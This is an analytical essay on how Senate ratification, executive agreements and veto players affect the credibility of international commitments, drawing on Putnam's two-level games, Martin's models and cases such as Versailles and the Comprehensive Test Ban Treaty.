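# Legislative Ratification, Separation of Powers and the Credibility of International Commitments

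## The credibility problem and the forms an international promise can take

A government's promise to limit its weapons, open its markets or hold back a technology is useful to another government only to the extent that the other has reason to believe it. Commitment credibility is how much reason other states have to expect a government to keep a promise once doing so becomes burdensome. Many lawyers and political scientists have held that a promise is more credible when a legislature approves it or writes it into law. Credibility is at issue whenever two rivals would each accept a limit only if the other kept to it, as would be the case for the United States and China in any agreement on advanced AI.

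Even a sincere promise can deserve doubt, because interests and leaders change. A government that accepts a cap on missiles while it is ahead may regret the cap once its rival catches up, and a new leader may have won election by opposing what a predecessor signed. Companies face the same problems with contracts, but they can rely on courts. States can turn to the International Court of Justice, but it hears only disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction and has no means of its own to make the loser comply.

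In *International Institutions*, Lisa Martin (2010) cites a 2003 finding that alliance members break their commitments about 25% of the time when war comes. They keep their word the rest of the time even though no court makes them, so promises between states clearly carry some weight. The question is why some carry more than others.

### Entry, performance and exit

An international promise can fail at entry, before it takes effect, when negotiators agree on a text and the president signs it but domestic approval never comes. President Clinton sent the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994. *Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008) describes it as still awaiting consent more than a decade later because a small, determined group of senators opposed it. President Bush had also urged the Senate to act. Political scientists call this involuntary defection, because the government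 wants the agreement but cannot deliver it.

Failure in performance comes later, when a state has approved an agreement but does not carry it out. This need not involve bad faith. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements* that many provisions in US agreements are not "self-executing", meaning that American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation, which turns the international obligation into domestic rules for officials and judges. If Congress never does, the obligation still binds the country abroad but may have little effect at home. Congress can also override an agreement inside the United States by passing a later law. The American Society of International Law's explainer *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes that this would put the country in breach of its duty to its partner, so American judges try hard to read the statute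 and the agreement as consistent.

Exit is the open abandonment of the promise. It can be lawful, since many agreements let a party leave after giving notice, but that does little to help a partner that has already dismantled its own weapons. In the United States, the decision to leave now rests largely with the president. *Presidential Control Over International Law* (Bradley and Goldsmith 2018) describes how presidents developed the authority to terminate international obligations as well as to make them, often without specific agreement from Congress.

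A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. Senate approval removes the risk at entry, but it does not by itself produce the implementing statute or stop a later president from withdrawing.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In the 1950s, American leaders were looking for ways to convince others that they would fight for distant allies. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to argue that states can make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands. In general, this means arranging matters so that breaking a promise later will be damaging to the state or legally difficult.

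The other answer is the costly signal, an act too costly for a government that is unlikely to keep its promise. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated the two ideas by when the cost is incurred. Leaders who tie their hands incur a cost only if they fail to follow through, for example because voters punish them for backing down (Fearon calls these "audience costs"). Leaders who sink costs incur them at the outset and cannot recover them, as when they mobilize troops. In Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon counted both as costly signals. Later writers, including Martin, tend to use "signal" for costs incurred at the outset and "commitment" for tied hands.

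Each method's timing determines which stage it can help with. Hands-tying helps with performance and exit because it raises the penalty for not delivering or for leaving. A government sinks costs at entry, which doesn't change its later temptations but does inform its partner, since a government that expected to break the agreement would have had less reason to incur them. Neither method prevents failure at entry, and a demanding approval procedure makes that failure more likely.

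Martin's model compares the two methods. State A decides whether to join an institution such as the World Trade Organization. State B then decides whether to cooperate with A, and if B does, A either cooperates in return or reneges. If both cooperate, B gains *b*, while A gains *r* if it is a reliable type and a smaller amount *u* if it is unreliable. B does not know A's type and assigns a probability *p* to A being reliable. If A reneges after B cooperates, A gains *a*, which is larger than *r* or *u*, and B loses *d*. Members of the institution that renege incur a penalty *c*.

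As an illustration, suppose *a* is 10, *r* is 8 and *u* is 3. With no institution, both types renege, since 10 exceeds both 8 and 3. A penalty *c* of 8 would cut the gain from reneging to 2, and even the unreliable type would cooperate. Martin thinks real institutions seldom achieve this. A penalty of 4 cuts the gain to 6, which deters the reliable type from reneging but not the unreliable one. Martin calls this a weak commitment, which requires *r* > *a* − *c* > *u*. Both types join, because joining does not itself reduce their payoffs, so B learns nothing from seeing A join. B cooperates only if its expected gain outweighs its expected loss, or *p* > *d*/(*b* + *d*). If B stands to gain 10 and lose 15, it must believe the probability that A is reliable is above 60%.

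Now suppose joining carries an entry fee, *z*, of 7. The reliable type still gains by joining (8 − 7 = 1), but the unreliable type, which planned to join and then renege, would lose (6 − 7 = −1) and stays out. B can therefore infer that a type that joins is reliable. At a fee of 5, the unreliable type again gains by joining and reneging (6 − 5 = 1), and at a fee of 9, neither type joins because even the reliable type would lose (8 − 9 = −1).

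Martin was writing about international institutions, but a domestic ratification procedure has the same two parts. The entry fee is the political effort of winning the vote, and the penalty is whatever the approved form adds to the consequences of breaking the promise. The model is also a reason for caution about claims that a vote makes a promise credible simply because it is hard to win. The effort required has to fall between two values that nobody can observe directly, and if it is too great, it shuts out governments that would have kept their word.

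The evidence Martin reviews is mixed. Jana von Stein studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which states promise to avoid certain currency restrictions. Von Stein found that the provision served only as a screen, because the states that accepted it would have found compliance easy anyway and the legal commitment added little. Yoram Haftel studied treaties that protect foreign investors and found that investment responded to treaties both sides had ratified but not to those they had only signed. Haftel's result suggests that the binding step matters, though investors may have ignored the signed treaties just because they were not yet in force.

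### Four American vehicles

A vehicle is the legal form in which a government makes a promise. American presidents have four main ones to choose from.

| Vehicle | Vote in Congress | Binding under international law? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; no vote in the House | Yes | Extradition treaty with Serbia |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Simple majorities in both houses, before or after negotiation | Yes | North American Free Trade Agreement |
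| Sole executive agreement | None | Yes | 1973 Vietnam peace agreement |
| Nonbinding pledge | None | No | 2026 Islamabad memorandum with Iran |

The Article II treaty is named after the article of the US Constitution that provides for it, and in American law "treaty" on its own usually means this kind of agreement. The president, not the Senate, ratifies it, after the Senate votes for a resolution that, in the wording given in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), advises and consents to ratification. If all 100 senators are present, 67 must vote in favor and 34 can block. The Senate may also attach reservations and other conditions, and Mulligan notes that under established practice the president must accept them to ratify.

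Congressional-executive agreements rest on an ordinary statute, which Congress can pass before or after the agreement is negotiated. In the ex post form, Congress votes on a text that the president has already negotiated, as it did with the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. In the ex ante form, Congress authorizes agreements on some subject in advance. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith 2020) points out that these advance statutes usually give little concrete guidance, and that a president can use one to bind the country before Congress or the public knows that the agreement exists. The timing matters a great deal for credibility, because a foreign government can learn something about support for a deal from a vote on its text, but very little from a vote held before the text was drafted. Hathaway, who wants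 congressional-executive agreements to replace nearly all Article II treaties, accepts only the ex post form as an adequate substitute.

For a sole executive agreement, the president relies only on constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. The extent of those powers is unsettled. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements for settling claims against foreign governments but has offered little further detail. Presidents still use them for important matters. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine among those for which the State Department cited only Article II. Presidents also make a smaller category of binding agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty, and the United States acquired its naval base at Guantánamo Bay this way.

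A nonbinding pledge creates no obligation under international law, though Mulligan adds that states may have strong moral and political reasons to comply with it. Important pledges can take this form, including the Islamabad memorandum, which the United States and Iran signed in June 2026, and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report the more significant pledges to Congress. This requirement does not give Congress a vote, and Congress usually receives the report after officials have concluded the pledge.

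### One obligation in international law

International law treats the three binding forms alike. Article 2(1)(a) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". The United States never ratified the convention, but according to Mulligan its courts and executive branch generally regard it as reflecting customary law, which binds states through their settled practice, on many matters. Julian Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, concludes that because international law has no separate category for executive agreements, they and treaties are perfect legal substitutes for a foreign partner. A president violates international law by breaking either one, even an agreement that no member of Congress ever saw.

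The three binding forms have the same status in international law, and only the nonbinding pledge differs. Any difference in credibility among the three must therefore come from inside the United States. It might come from what the vote reveals about political support, how readily courts apply the agreement, or limits on a president's power to withdraw from it.

### How often presidents use each one

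The Constitution describes only the Article II treaty, which presidents now seldom use. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith report that executive agreements make up well over 90% of the international agreements the United States has concluded since the late 1930s, and that the main type is the ex ante congressional-executive agreement. More recent records are consistent with this. In the reports it had published by July 2026, the State Department cited statutes more often than any other authority for executive agreements, although some of those statutes do not expressly authorize agreements.

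Presidents have submitted far fewer treaties to the Senate since the 1990s. Clinton submitted about 23 a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about five; Trump submitted five in total during the first three and a half years of his first term. By comparison, Hathaway and colleagues obtained 5,689 State Department memos on executive agreements covering 1989 to 2017, or roughly 200 a year. At that rate, treaties made up about a tenth of treaties and executive agreements combined under Clinton, and between 2% and 3% under Obama. These shares are rough because they compare treaties submitted with executive agreements concluded, and because the yearly number of executive agreements also fell somewhat. Senate approvals have declined too, and Nyarko counts only 19 under Obama.

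The shortage of treaties seems to have continued. As of August 2026, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' online list, *Treaties*, showed only one treaty document for the Congress that began in January 2025, an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases. The list has gaps, so it is better evidence that the number is low than that it is exactly one.

The most recent official count of international commitments made outside the treaty process comes from *International Commitments* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The State Department reported 311 agreements and nonbinding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025. The true number is higher, because that total leaves out classified documents and the reporting law exempts nonbinding pledges that the Defense Department and the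 intelligence agencies make under their own authority. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2022), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway assembled more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements and concluded that these increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

Hardly any other government has this range of routes to a binding commitment. Hathaway compared the procedures of nearly every country and found that most make international law the way they make domestic law; the two-thirds vote in one chamber has almost no parallel abroad. China poses a different problem, because its legislature ratifies important treaties under the direction of the ruling party. The American system is useful for research because it lets scholars compare promises that the same state made with the same force in international law but very different amounts of legislative approval. The comparison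 is weaker because presidents choose the route, and they may save the Senate vote for promises they already expect the country to keep.

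## Two-level games and the effect of a ratification vote on bargaining

A domestic ratification vote affects an agreement well before the vote takes place, because negotiators try not to sign anything they expect to be voted down. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) gave the account of this process that most later work on ratification starts from.

### The two tables

Putnam imagined a national leader playing at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, and legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups sit at the domestic one. Any move the leader makes counts at both tables, and a move that makes sense at one, such as giving up territory, may be ruinous at the other.

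In the model, negotiators first agree on a text, and then each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic decision needed for an agreement to work. A Senate vote counts, and so does a labor movement's decision to go along with an austerity program its government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. The model doesn't require a democracy. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Both sides must approve the same text, so an amendment by one side amounts to a rejection unless the other accepts it.

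The central idea is the win-set, the set of agreements that would win the required approval at home in a straight yes-or-no vote. Two governments can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap. Other things being equal, larger win-sets make overlap more likely.

Putnam also distinguished involuntary defection, in which a government fails to win approval at home, from voluntary defection, in which it reneges by choice. The usual remedies for cheating, such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again, do little to prevent involuntary defection, since an honest president can still lack the votes. For this reason, German officials in the mid-1980s doubted that President Reagan could keep his promises to cut the budget deficit, however well-intentioned they thought he was. Partners may also struggle to tell which kind of defection has occurred, because a government that has changed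 its mind has a motive to blame its legislature.

Putnam's main case was the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. The Germans and Japanese irreversibly enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted. Carter could have kept the benefits and dropped his unpopular promise, and opponents in Congress were still blocking decontrol. But in April 1979 he ordered a gradual decontrol that did not need their votes. This brought prices up to world levels by October 1981, some months late.

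No legislature had ratified Carter's pledge, so Bonn counts against the claim that only a vote makes a promise believable. Putnam's explanation is that breaking the pledge would have done serious political and diplomatic damage. During the talks, the other governments had worried mainly about whether Carter could deliver. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn beforehand and persuaded the German chancellor that immediate decontrol was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was feasible.

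### What enlarges or shrinks a win-set

Legislators voting on an agreement compare it with no agreement, because a better agreement is not on offer. The less they would suffer without a deal, the smaller the win-set. Putnam therefore expected relatively self-sufficient countries, such as the United States, to make fewer agreements and bargain harder over those they make.

Disagreement at home can make an international agreement easier or harder to reach, depending on the voting rule. In Putnam's example, 45% of constituents would accept only agreement A, 45% would accept only agreement B, and 10% would accept either. Each agreement then has 55% support, so a negotiator who needs a simple majority can sign whichever one the other country prefers. If 90% would accept only A, the negotiator could get only A ratified. With a two-thirds requirement, however, neither agreement would pass in the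 divided country, although everyone there prefers at least one of them to no agreement.

Putnam thought that domestic interests are usually more alike on arms control. Hardly anyone complains that a treaty cuts the opponent's weapons too deeply, and people differ mainly in how willing they are to risk a breakdown in talks to win more concessions. Domestic division therefore mostly takes the form of hard-liners threatening to block the deal.

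Leaders can also enlarge their own win-sets. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements to vote for the Panama Canal Treaty. Such inducements are worth offering only if they change a vote, so a small favor to an undecided senator can do more for ratification than a large national benefit. Strong party discipline also enlarges the win-set, since a leader can count on support for a wider range of agreements. Publicity often shrinks it, because it tends to draw in people who would lose little if the talks failed.

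The approval rule influences the size of the win-set most directly. Putnam thought that a two-thirds requirement would almost certainly produce a smaller win-set than a simple majority. He also thought that the American separation of powers strengthens US negotiators but makes other governments warier of dealing with them.

### Schelling's conjecture

The idea that a domestic constraint can help a negotiator abroad comes from Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that negotiators often gain power from being visibly unable to make concessions. If an executive can sign only what the law allows, and the other side knows it, demanding more is pointless. Political scientists call this idea Schelling's conjecture.

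Suppose two countries are negotiating a limit on some activity of the United States. The limit has strictness *x*, and the status quo of no limit is 0. The 100 senators have ideal points running from 1 to 100, and each prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own. A senator whose ideal point is 30 would prefer a limit of 59, which is 29 away, to no limit, which is 30 away, but would vote against a limit of 61. In general, senators vote yes if their ideal points are greater than *x*/2.

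If the president needs 51 votes, the deciding senator is at 50, since 51 senators have ideal points of 50 or more. That senator accepts any limit below 100. If the president needs 67 votes, the deciding senator is at 34, and the limit has to be below 68.

Now suppose the other country wants the strictest possible limit and refuses to sign anything less strict than some minimum. To compare the voting rules, assume the negotiators agree on the midpoint between that minimum and the strictest limit the Senate would accept.

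| Other country's minimum | If 51 votes are enough | If 67 votes are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Deal between 40 and 100; midpoint 70 | Deal between 40 and 68; midpoint 54 |
| 75 | Deal between 75 and 100; midpoint 87.5 | No deal |

When the other country's minimum is 40, the two-thirds rule gets the United States a lighter limit. Even the senators in the middle, at 50 and 51, are better off, since 54 is much closer to what they want than 70. When the minimum is 75, the same rule prevents an agreement, although these senators would have preferred a limit of 75 to no limit. Schelling warned that a negotiator could become committed to a position that the other side could not meet. The danger is greater if both countries have demanding domestic procedures, because each country's constraint can rule out deals that the other's would permit.

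American negotiators do cite domestic constraints to win concessions. During the Panama Canal talks, the secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. This is weak evidence that the tactic works, since nobody knows what terms Panama would have obtained from a president who needed only 51. Putnam found a somewhat better case in the 1954 talks over Trieste, a port that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed. The Italian government said two or three times that it could lose an election without a concession, and the British negotiator recalled that this almost always worked. By the same logic, diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship gain less by citing domestic pressure, because other governments are less likely to believe them.

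The more convincingly a president says that the Senate may refuse, the less credible a signed agreement becomes, because the partner has less reason to expect it to take effect. Putnam noted that a partner in doubt will ask for more in return, and may pretend to be in doubt to get it. Ideally, the president would persuade the partner that this deal is certain to pass and that a slightly more generous one would fail. In the example, a limit of 67 wins exactly 67 votes and a limit of 68 wins only 66, but this is harder to show in a real Senate, where senators' ideal points are not public.

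A two-thirds rule therefore makes some agreements impossible and improves the terms of others. Until the vote, it gives the partner another reason to doubt that the country will join. A successful vote removes that doubt, although a later president may still withdraw. Martin answers Putnam's gloomier conclusions by arguing that legislatures help cooperation overall because they make promises more believable.

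### Why presidents sign agreements that fail

In the senator example, no agreement loses a vote, because both negotiators know where every senator stands and would not sign one that would fail. The obvious explanation for defeats at home is uncertainty. Suppose every senator's ideal point is four points lower than the president believes. The president signs a limit of 65, expecting 68 votes, but gets only 64, and the agreement fails.

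Presidents can talk to legislators, so it is puzzling that they would remain uncertain about the legislature. *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris 2010) takes up this puzzle after reviewing earlier formal models. Keisuke Iida showed in 1996 that an executive who is poorly informed about the legislature risks involuntary defection, but Iida's model did not let legislators lie. In 1997, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff pointed to elections held between the negotiation and the vote, which can replace the legislators the executive consulted and make that consultation useless.

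Kibris kept the same legislators throughout and let them misrepresent their views. Possible agreements lie on a line, with the foreign executive's ideal at −1, the domestic executive's at 0, and the status quo at 1. The legislature's ideal, *t*, lies between 0 and 1, and the executives regard every value as equally likely. Everyone therefore wants some cooperation, but the legislature wants less than its own executive. The legislature makes a public statement about *t*, the executives bargain, and the legislature then accepts or rejects the result.

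Suppose the legislature reported its ideal point, *t*, truthfully and the executives believed it. If *t* were above 0.5, the executives would choose an agreement at 2*t* − 1, which is just good enough to pass. A legislature with an ideal point of 0.6 would get 0.2, which is as far from its ideal as the status quo. If it claimed an ideal point of 0.8, the executives would choose 0.6, exactly what it wanted. Legislators therefore have a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, and the executives know this and discount what they hear. Kibris proved that in this model the legislature cannot convey any information, even roughly whether *t* is high or low.

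The executives then have to guess *t*. If the domestic executive is risk-neutral, they settle on 0, and the legislature rejects the agreement whenever *t* is above 0.5, which is half the time. A more cautious executive accepts a less ambitious deal to improve the chance of ratification. If the executive's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, the same equations give an agreement at 0.2 and a 40% chance of rejection. Kibris concluded that a hawkish legislature does better with a cautious executive, even though caution is usually a weakness in bargaining.

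The result is closely connected to Schelling's conjecture. A reluctant legislature gets better terms, so legislators overstate their reluctance and their warnings stop being informative. But the complete breakdown of communication depends on strong assumptions that statements are public and carry no penalty, and that a single group decides the outcome. In practice, senators may suffer for breaking a public pledge, and a president can consult them in private. Kibris claimed only that ratification can fail despite communication, not that it fails whenever there is uncertainty.

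Kibris's opening example involved plenty of communication. On March 1, 2003, the Turkish parliament rejected an agreement to let 62,000 American troops cross Turkey and invade Iraq from the north. Less than a month earlier, it had approved a resolution allowing an American advance party to modernize ports and airports, which led both governments to expect parliament to approve the troop agreement as well. Ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were already waiting off the Turkish coast.

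### Versailles, 1919–20

The best-known American ratification failure is the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the war with Germany and created the League of Nations. Kibris counts it as an involuntary defection caused by a misjudgment. President Wilson believed that the Senate would not dare to reject the treaty. When he discovered otherwise, he traveled 8,000 miles around the country to win over the public, and suffered a stroke from the effort.

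Putnam read the same history differently, citing evidence that perhaps 80% of the Senate and the public would have accepted the treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain, France and the other main signatories would have accepted the reservations. Wilson refused to accept them, and Putnam quotes him telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." In the last vote, in March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty with reservations and 35 opposed it, which left it seven votes short.

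Kibris's reading explains why Wilson brought home a treaty that the Senate would not approve as it stood. Putnam's reading better explains the final outcome, because by then an acceptable version existed and Wilson refused it. Putnam treated the chief negotiator's veto as a general feature of two-level games, so far fewer agreements may be possible than both legislatures would approve. If the Senate had needed only a simple majority instead of two-thirds, it would have approved the treaty in 1920, but Wilson could still have declined to ratify it.

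Versailles also fits awkwardly into the division between voluntary and involuntary defection. Wilson wanted the treaty and could probably have got a version of it ratified, but chose not to. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the demand for reservations, may have been bargaining in the way Schelling described. Putnam suggested that Lodge could reasonably have voted against the first text in the hope of getting a second that was better for the United States and still acceptable abroad. If so, Lodge correctly judged that the allies would accept a revised text, but didn't foresee that Wilson would refuse it.

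### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, on September 24, 1996. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that Republican senators opposed it from the start. They argued that it would interfere with modernizing American weapons and that other countries could cheat without detection. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 in favor and 51 against.

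The treaty would also have failed under a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule does not explain this defeat. Uncertainty does not explain why the vote went ahead either. According to Kibris, it had become clear during the committee hearings that the treaty lacked the votes, and the administration tried and failed to postpone the vote. Clinton may have misjudged the Senate in 1996, or signed hoping that a later Senate would be friendlier. Either way, the other signatories had an American promise that the president had wanted to keep but could not bring into force.

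Outright defeats like this are rare. The Council on Foreign Relations counts only 22 treaties that the Senate has ever voted down on the floor. That count is a poor measure of how safe a signed treaty is, because a president who expects to lose can avoid a vote, as later presidents did with the test ban. In 2009 President Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he lacked the votes and put his effort into New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, which the Senate approved. The first Trump administration explicitly declined to resubmit the test ban, so the failure to ratify, involuntary at first, became a choice at least under Trump. President Biden supported the treaty but did not press for another vote.

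The American defeat also affects other countries, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. As of September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44 were not among them. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In Putnam's terms, the agreement must be in 44 win-sets at once, and a legislature that expects other states to hold out has less reason to put effort into approving it.

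Yet the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017. Although the Senate rejected the test ban treaty, the United States has so far visibly acted as the treaty would have required, while Russia's ratification did not prevent a reversal. This is only modest evidence that ratification is unimportant. The United States had already carried out more than half of the world's 2,000-plus nuclear explosions and may have had little to gain from more, so until recently the moratorium may not have been a hard test of credibility.

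That may be changing. In October 2025 President Trump announced an order to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although Energy Secretary Chris Wright quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 remarks published by the group as *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps toward explosive testing that year, but he believed it was still exploring its options. Russia has also threatened to resume testing. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) that officials in Moscow blame the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force, saying Washington does not want to bind itself.

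The Trump administration accuses both China and Russia of secret low-yield tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both governments deny it. The most specific accusation concerns a seismic event in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's former test site. The treaty organization's monitoring network is already running, but in October 2026 the Arms Control Association called the data from it and other civilian networks inconclusive.

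If the treaty were in force, its members could request a short-notice inspection on the ground. Without that option, the United States is working on better ways to detect tests from a distance. On September 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to get better at recognizing small nuclear explosions. Senators who opposed the treaty in 1999 argued that cheating would go undetected. Inspections might now settle an accusation of cheating, but they cannot begin until the United States and the other holdouts ratify.

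## Lisa Martin's case that legislatures make commitments credible

In the test ban case, the Senate stopped a president from keeping a promise. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures generally have the opposite effect. In her account, when legislators regularly take part in making foreign policy, other governments have more reason to believe the resulting promises, and cooperation becomes deeper and more stable. She limited this claim to established democracies, both parliamentary and presidential.

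### Why it is risky to leave the legislature out

Martin's argument starts with what happens after an agreement is signed. Most agreements require some action at home, such as spending money, changing the tax code or giving inspectors new powers, and in a democracy the legislature controls most of these actions. Alm and Burkhart, political scientists who reviewed the book, stress that Martin looked for legislative influence mainly at this stage, and less in the bargaining that Putnam had described.

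An executive therefore can't avoid the legislature by choosing a procedure that doesn't require a vote. A president who concludes an executive agreement may still need an appropriation the next year. Legislators who resent being left out can refuse the money, fail to pass the implementing legislation, or hold up something else the president wants.

Foreign governments can see this risk, so they discount promises from an executive acting alone. Martin's remedy is "institutionalized" participation, in which settled rules or routines give legislators a say while the policy can still change. A committee might have to approve the negotiating position, or a statute might set the terms of any deal in advance. Objections then come out early, so negotiators drop the terms that would fail, and legislators who helped shape the rest have less reason to block the agreement later.

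Suppose a foreign government gains 10 from an agreement if the other country's legislature implements it, and loses 15 if not, because it has already made its own concessions. If the chance of implementation is 50%, the foreign government loses 2.5 on average and should refuse. Now suppose legislators join the negotiations early and insist on removing a clause. This cuts the foreign government's gain to 8 but raises the chance of implementation to 80%. It now gains 3.4 on average, even though the terms are worse.

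A legislature can use the same power to influence an agreement during negotiations or to obstruct it after signature. Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, give the example of a free trade agreement that the United States and the Central American countries signed in 2004. Some members had still not ratified it by early 2006, when a Costa Rican presidential candidate threatened to stop it. By then his objections could do little except delay or kill the deal. If negotiators had addressed them in 2003, Costa Rica's signature might have been more reliable.

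Early participation also makes influence harder to see. Because executives try to avoid losing a vote, a legislature that appears idle may be getting its way. Martin emphasizes this plausible point, but a powerless legislature would also appear idle. Her argument therefore has to rest on results, particularly whether governments with involved legislatures carry out more of what they promise.

Martin also saw the relationship between the branches as an exchange in which legislators get influence over policy and the executive gets promises that foreigners will believe. She expected legislators to demand a formal role mainly when they disagree with the executive, since otherwise they can leave the work to the executive. If so, legislatures will participate most in the promises that face the most opposition at home, and a simple comparison of promises made with and without their participation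 will understate how much it helps.

### Sanctions, food aid and the European Union

A country that cuts off trade with another usually needs its allies to do the same, and they will hesitate if they suspect it will soon lift its own restrictions. Martin found that Congress's behavior on sanctions varied substantially with which party controlled which branch. When the branches were in conflict, Congress gave itself a formal role in the policy. Martin concluded that this role made the American commitment more credible, citing greater cooperation from other countries as evidence.

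The book also covers the debate over most-favored-nation status for China, which meant ordinary tariff rates. In 1993 President Clinton used an executive order rather than a statute to make renewal depend on progress in human rights. He dropped the condition a year later. The episode is consistent with Martin's argument, since Clinton could drop the condition without a vote in Congress.

Cooperation from abroad is an imperfect measure of credibility, though. Congress is probably most willing to legislate against widely disliked governments, which other countries are more willing to punish anyway. Many governments were already pressuring South Africa when Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and imposed sanctions in 1986, and Martin treated South Africa as an outlier.

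Food aid gave Martin a longer history to study, including aid to Egypt and India. A single shipment requires little trust, but a government that Washington asks to change its policies over several years in return for food has to believe the food will keep coming, and Congress controls the money. Martin found that attempts to use food aid in ways that required long-term commitments had not succeeded without congressional support.

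The test of credibility here is whether the policy worked. This test is demanding but imprecise, because a recipient may refuse to change for its own reasons. Presidents may also win congressional support most easily for the programs that were most likely to succeed anyway.

The European evidence is better. European Union directives set goals that member states must turn into national law by a deadline, so researchers can measure what share of them each country has implemented. Martin found that countries whose parliaments took an early and active part in negotiations had much higher implementation rates. Her detailed case study was Denmark, where ministers need a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they negotiate on important matters in Brussels.

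Every member state has to implement the same directives, sometimes including ones it voted against, so the Danish parliament probably didn't just pick easy promises. But Denmark differs from other members in more than its parliament, and an efficient civil service would also raise the implementation rate.

Alm and Burkhart admired the historical chapters but noted that Martin relied mostly on other researchers' data and did not consider environmental agreements. Sanctions, food aid and European directives also do not closely resemble a bargain in which two rivals limit their own power, where each side may worry less about slow implementation than about secret cheating or sudden withdrawal.

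### Veto players protect whatever is already in place

Later researchers tested related claims on much larger sets of cases. Many counted veto players, the people or bodies who must consent before policy can change. A legislature is one kind of veto player, but a coalition partner or an army can be another.

Mansfield and colleagues studied trade agreements among 194 countries from 1950 to 1999. They had about 340,000 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year, and a measure of how widely each country divided the power to block policy. Raising one country's score from the average to the highest in the sample cut the predicted probability of an agreement by more than 50%. Raising both countries' scores cut it by more than 75%. The effect was larger for customs unions and other deep arrangements. They argue that these arrangements impose larger losses on some groups, so at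 least one veto player is more likely to have a reason to object.

Democracy itself had the opposite effect. With veto players held constant, the estimates imply that a full democracy has more than twice a full autocracy's odds of signing. But a full democracy with the maximum number of veto players has roughly the same odds as a full autocracy with an average number.

These results count against Martin's claim that legislative participation increases cooperation, at least if cooperation is measured by the number of agreements. They weaken her claim about credibility much less, because Mansfield and colleagues counted signatures, and a country could sign fewer agreements but keep more of them. Their measure also cannot distinguish between a legislature that helps from the start and one that waits and then refuses.

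Veto players may also change an agreement before accepting it. Elsig and Allee (2017), in *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, used more than a dozen measures of trade agreement design and found that veto players systematically influence what agreements include or leave out. This looks like the early participation that Martin recommends. But a promise may then be reliable partly because legislators have removed whatever would have been hard to do.

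Rulings by the World Trade Organization (WTO) allow a more direct test of performance, since a government that loses a case has to change something. In cases against the United States, the president could sometimes make the change by executive order, but otherwise Congress had to amend a law. Brewster and Chilton, in *The Supply Side of Compliance with the WTO*, examined the complaints brought against the United States before 2012 and found that it complied more often, and sooner, when the executive could act alone. Which institution had to act was the most important predictor of compliance they found.

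The United States had lost only 37 of these cases, and Chilton, in *Veto Players and Compliance with International Law*, concedes that it is hard to conclude much from so few. He points to a later study by Lauren Peritz, which covered WTO disputes against all countries. Peritz estimated how much two countries would have traded without the ruling, and inferred that the losing government had complied if the two actually traded more. She also found that veto players hinder compliance.

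Research on human rights has found the opposite. Other governments rarely retaliate when a state mistreats its own citizens, so a human rights treaty depends heavily on people at home to enforce it. Lupu (2015), in *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements*, studied how the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights affected five outcomes: freedom of speech, religious freedom, torture, political imprisonment and disappearances. On all five, ratification did more to reduce violations in countries with more legislative veto players.

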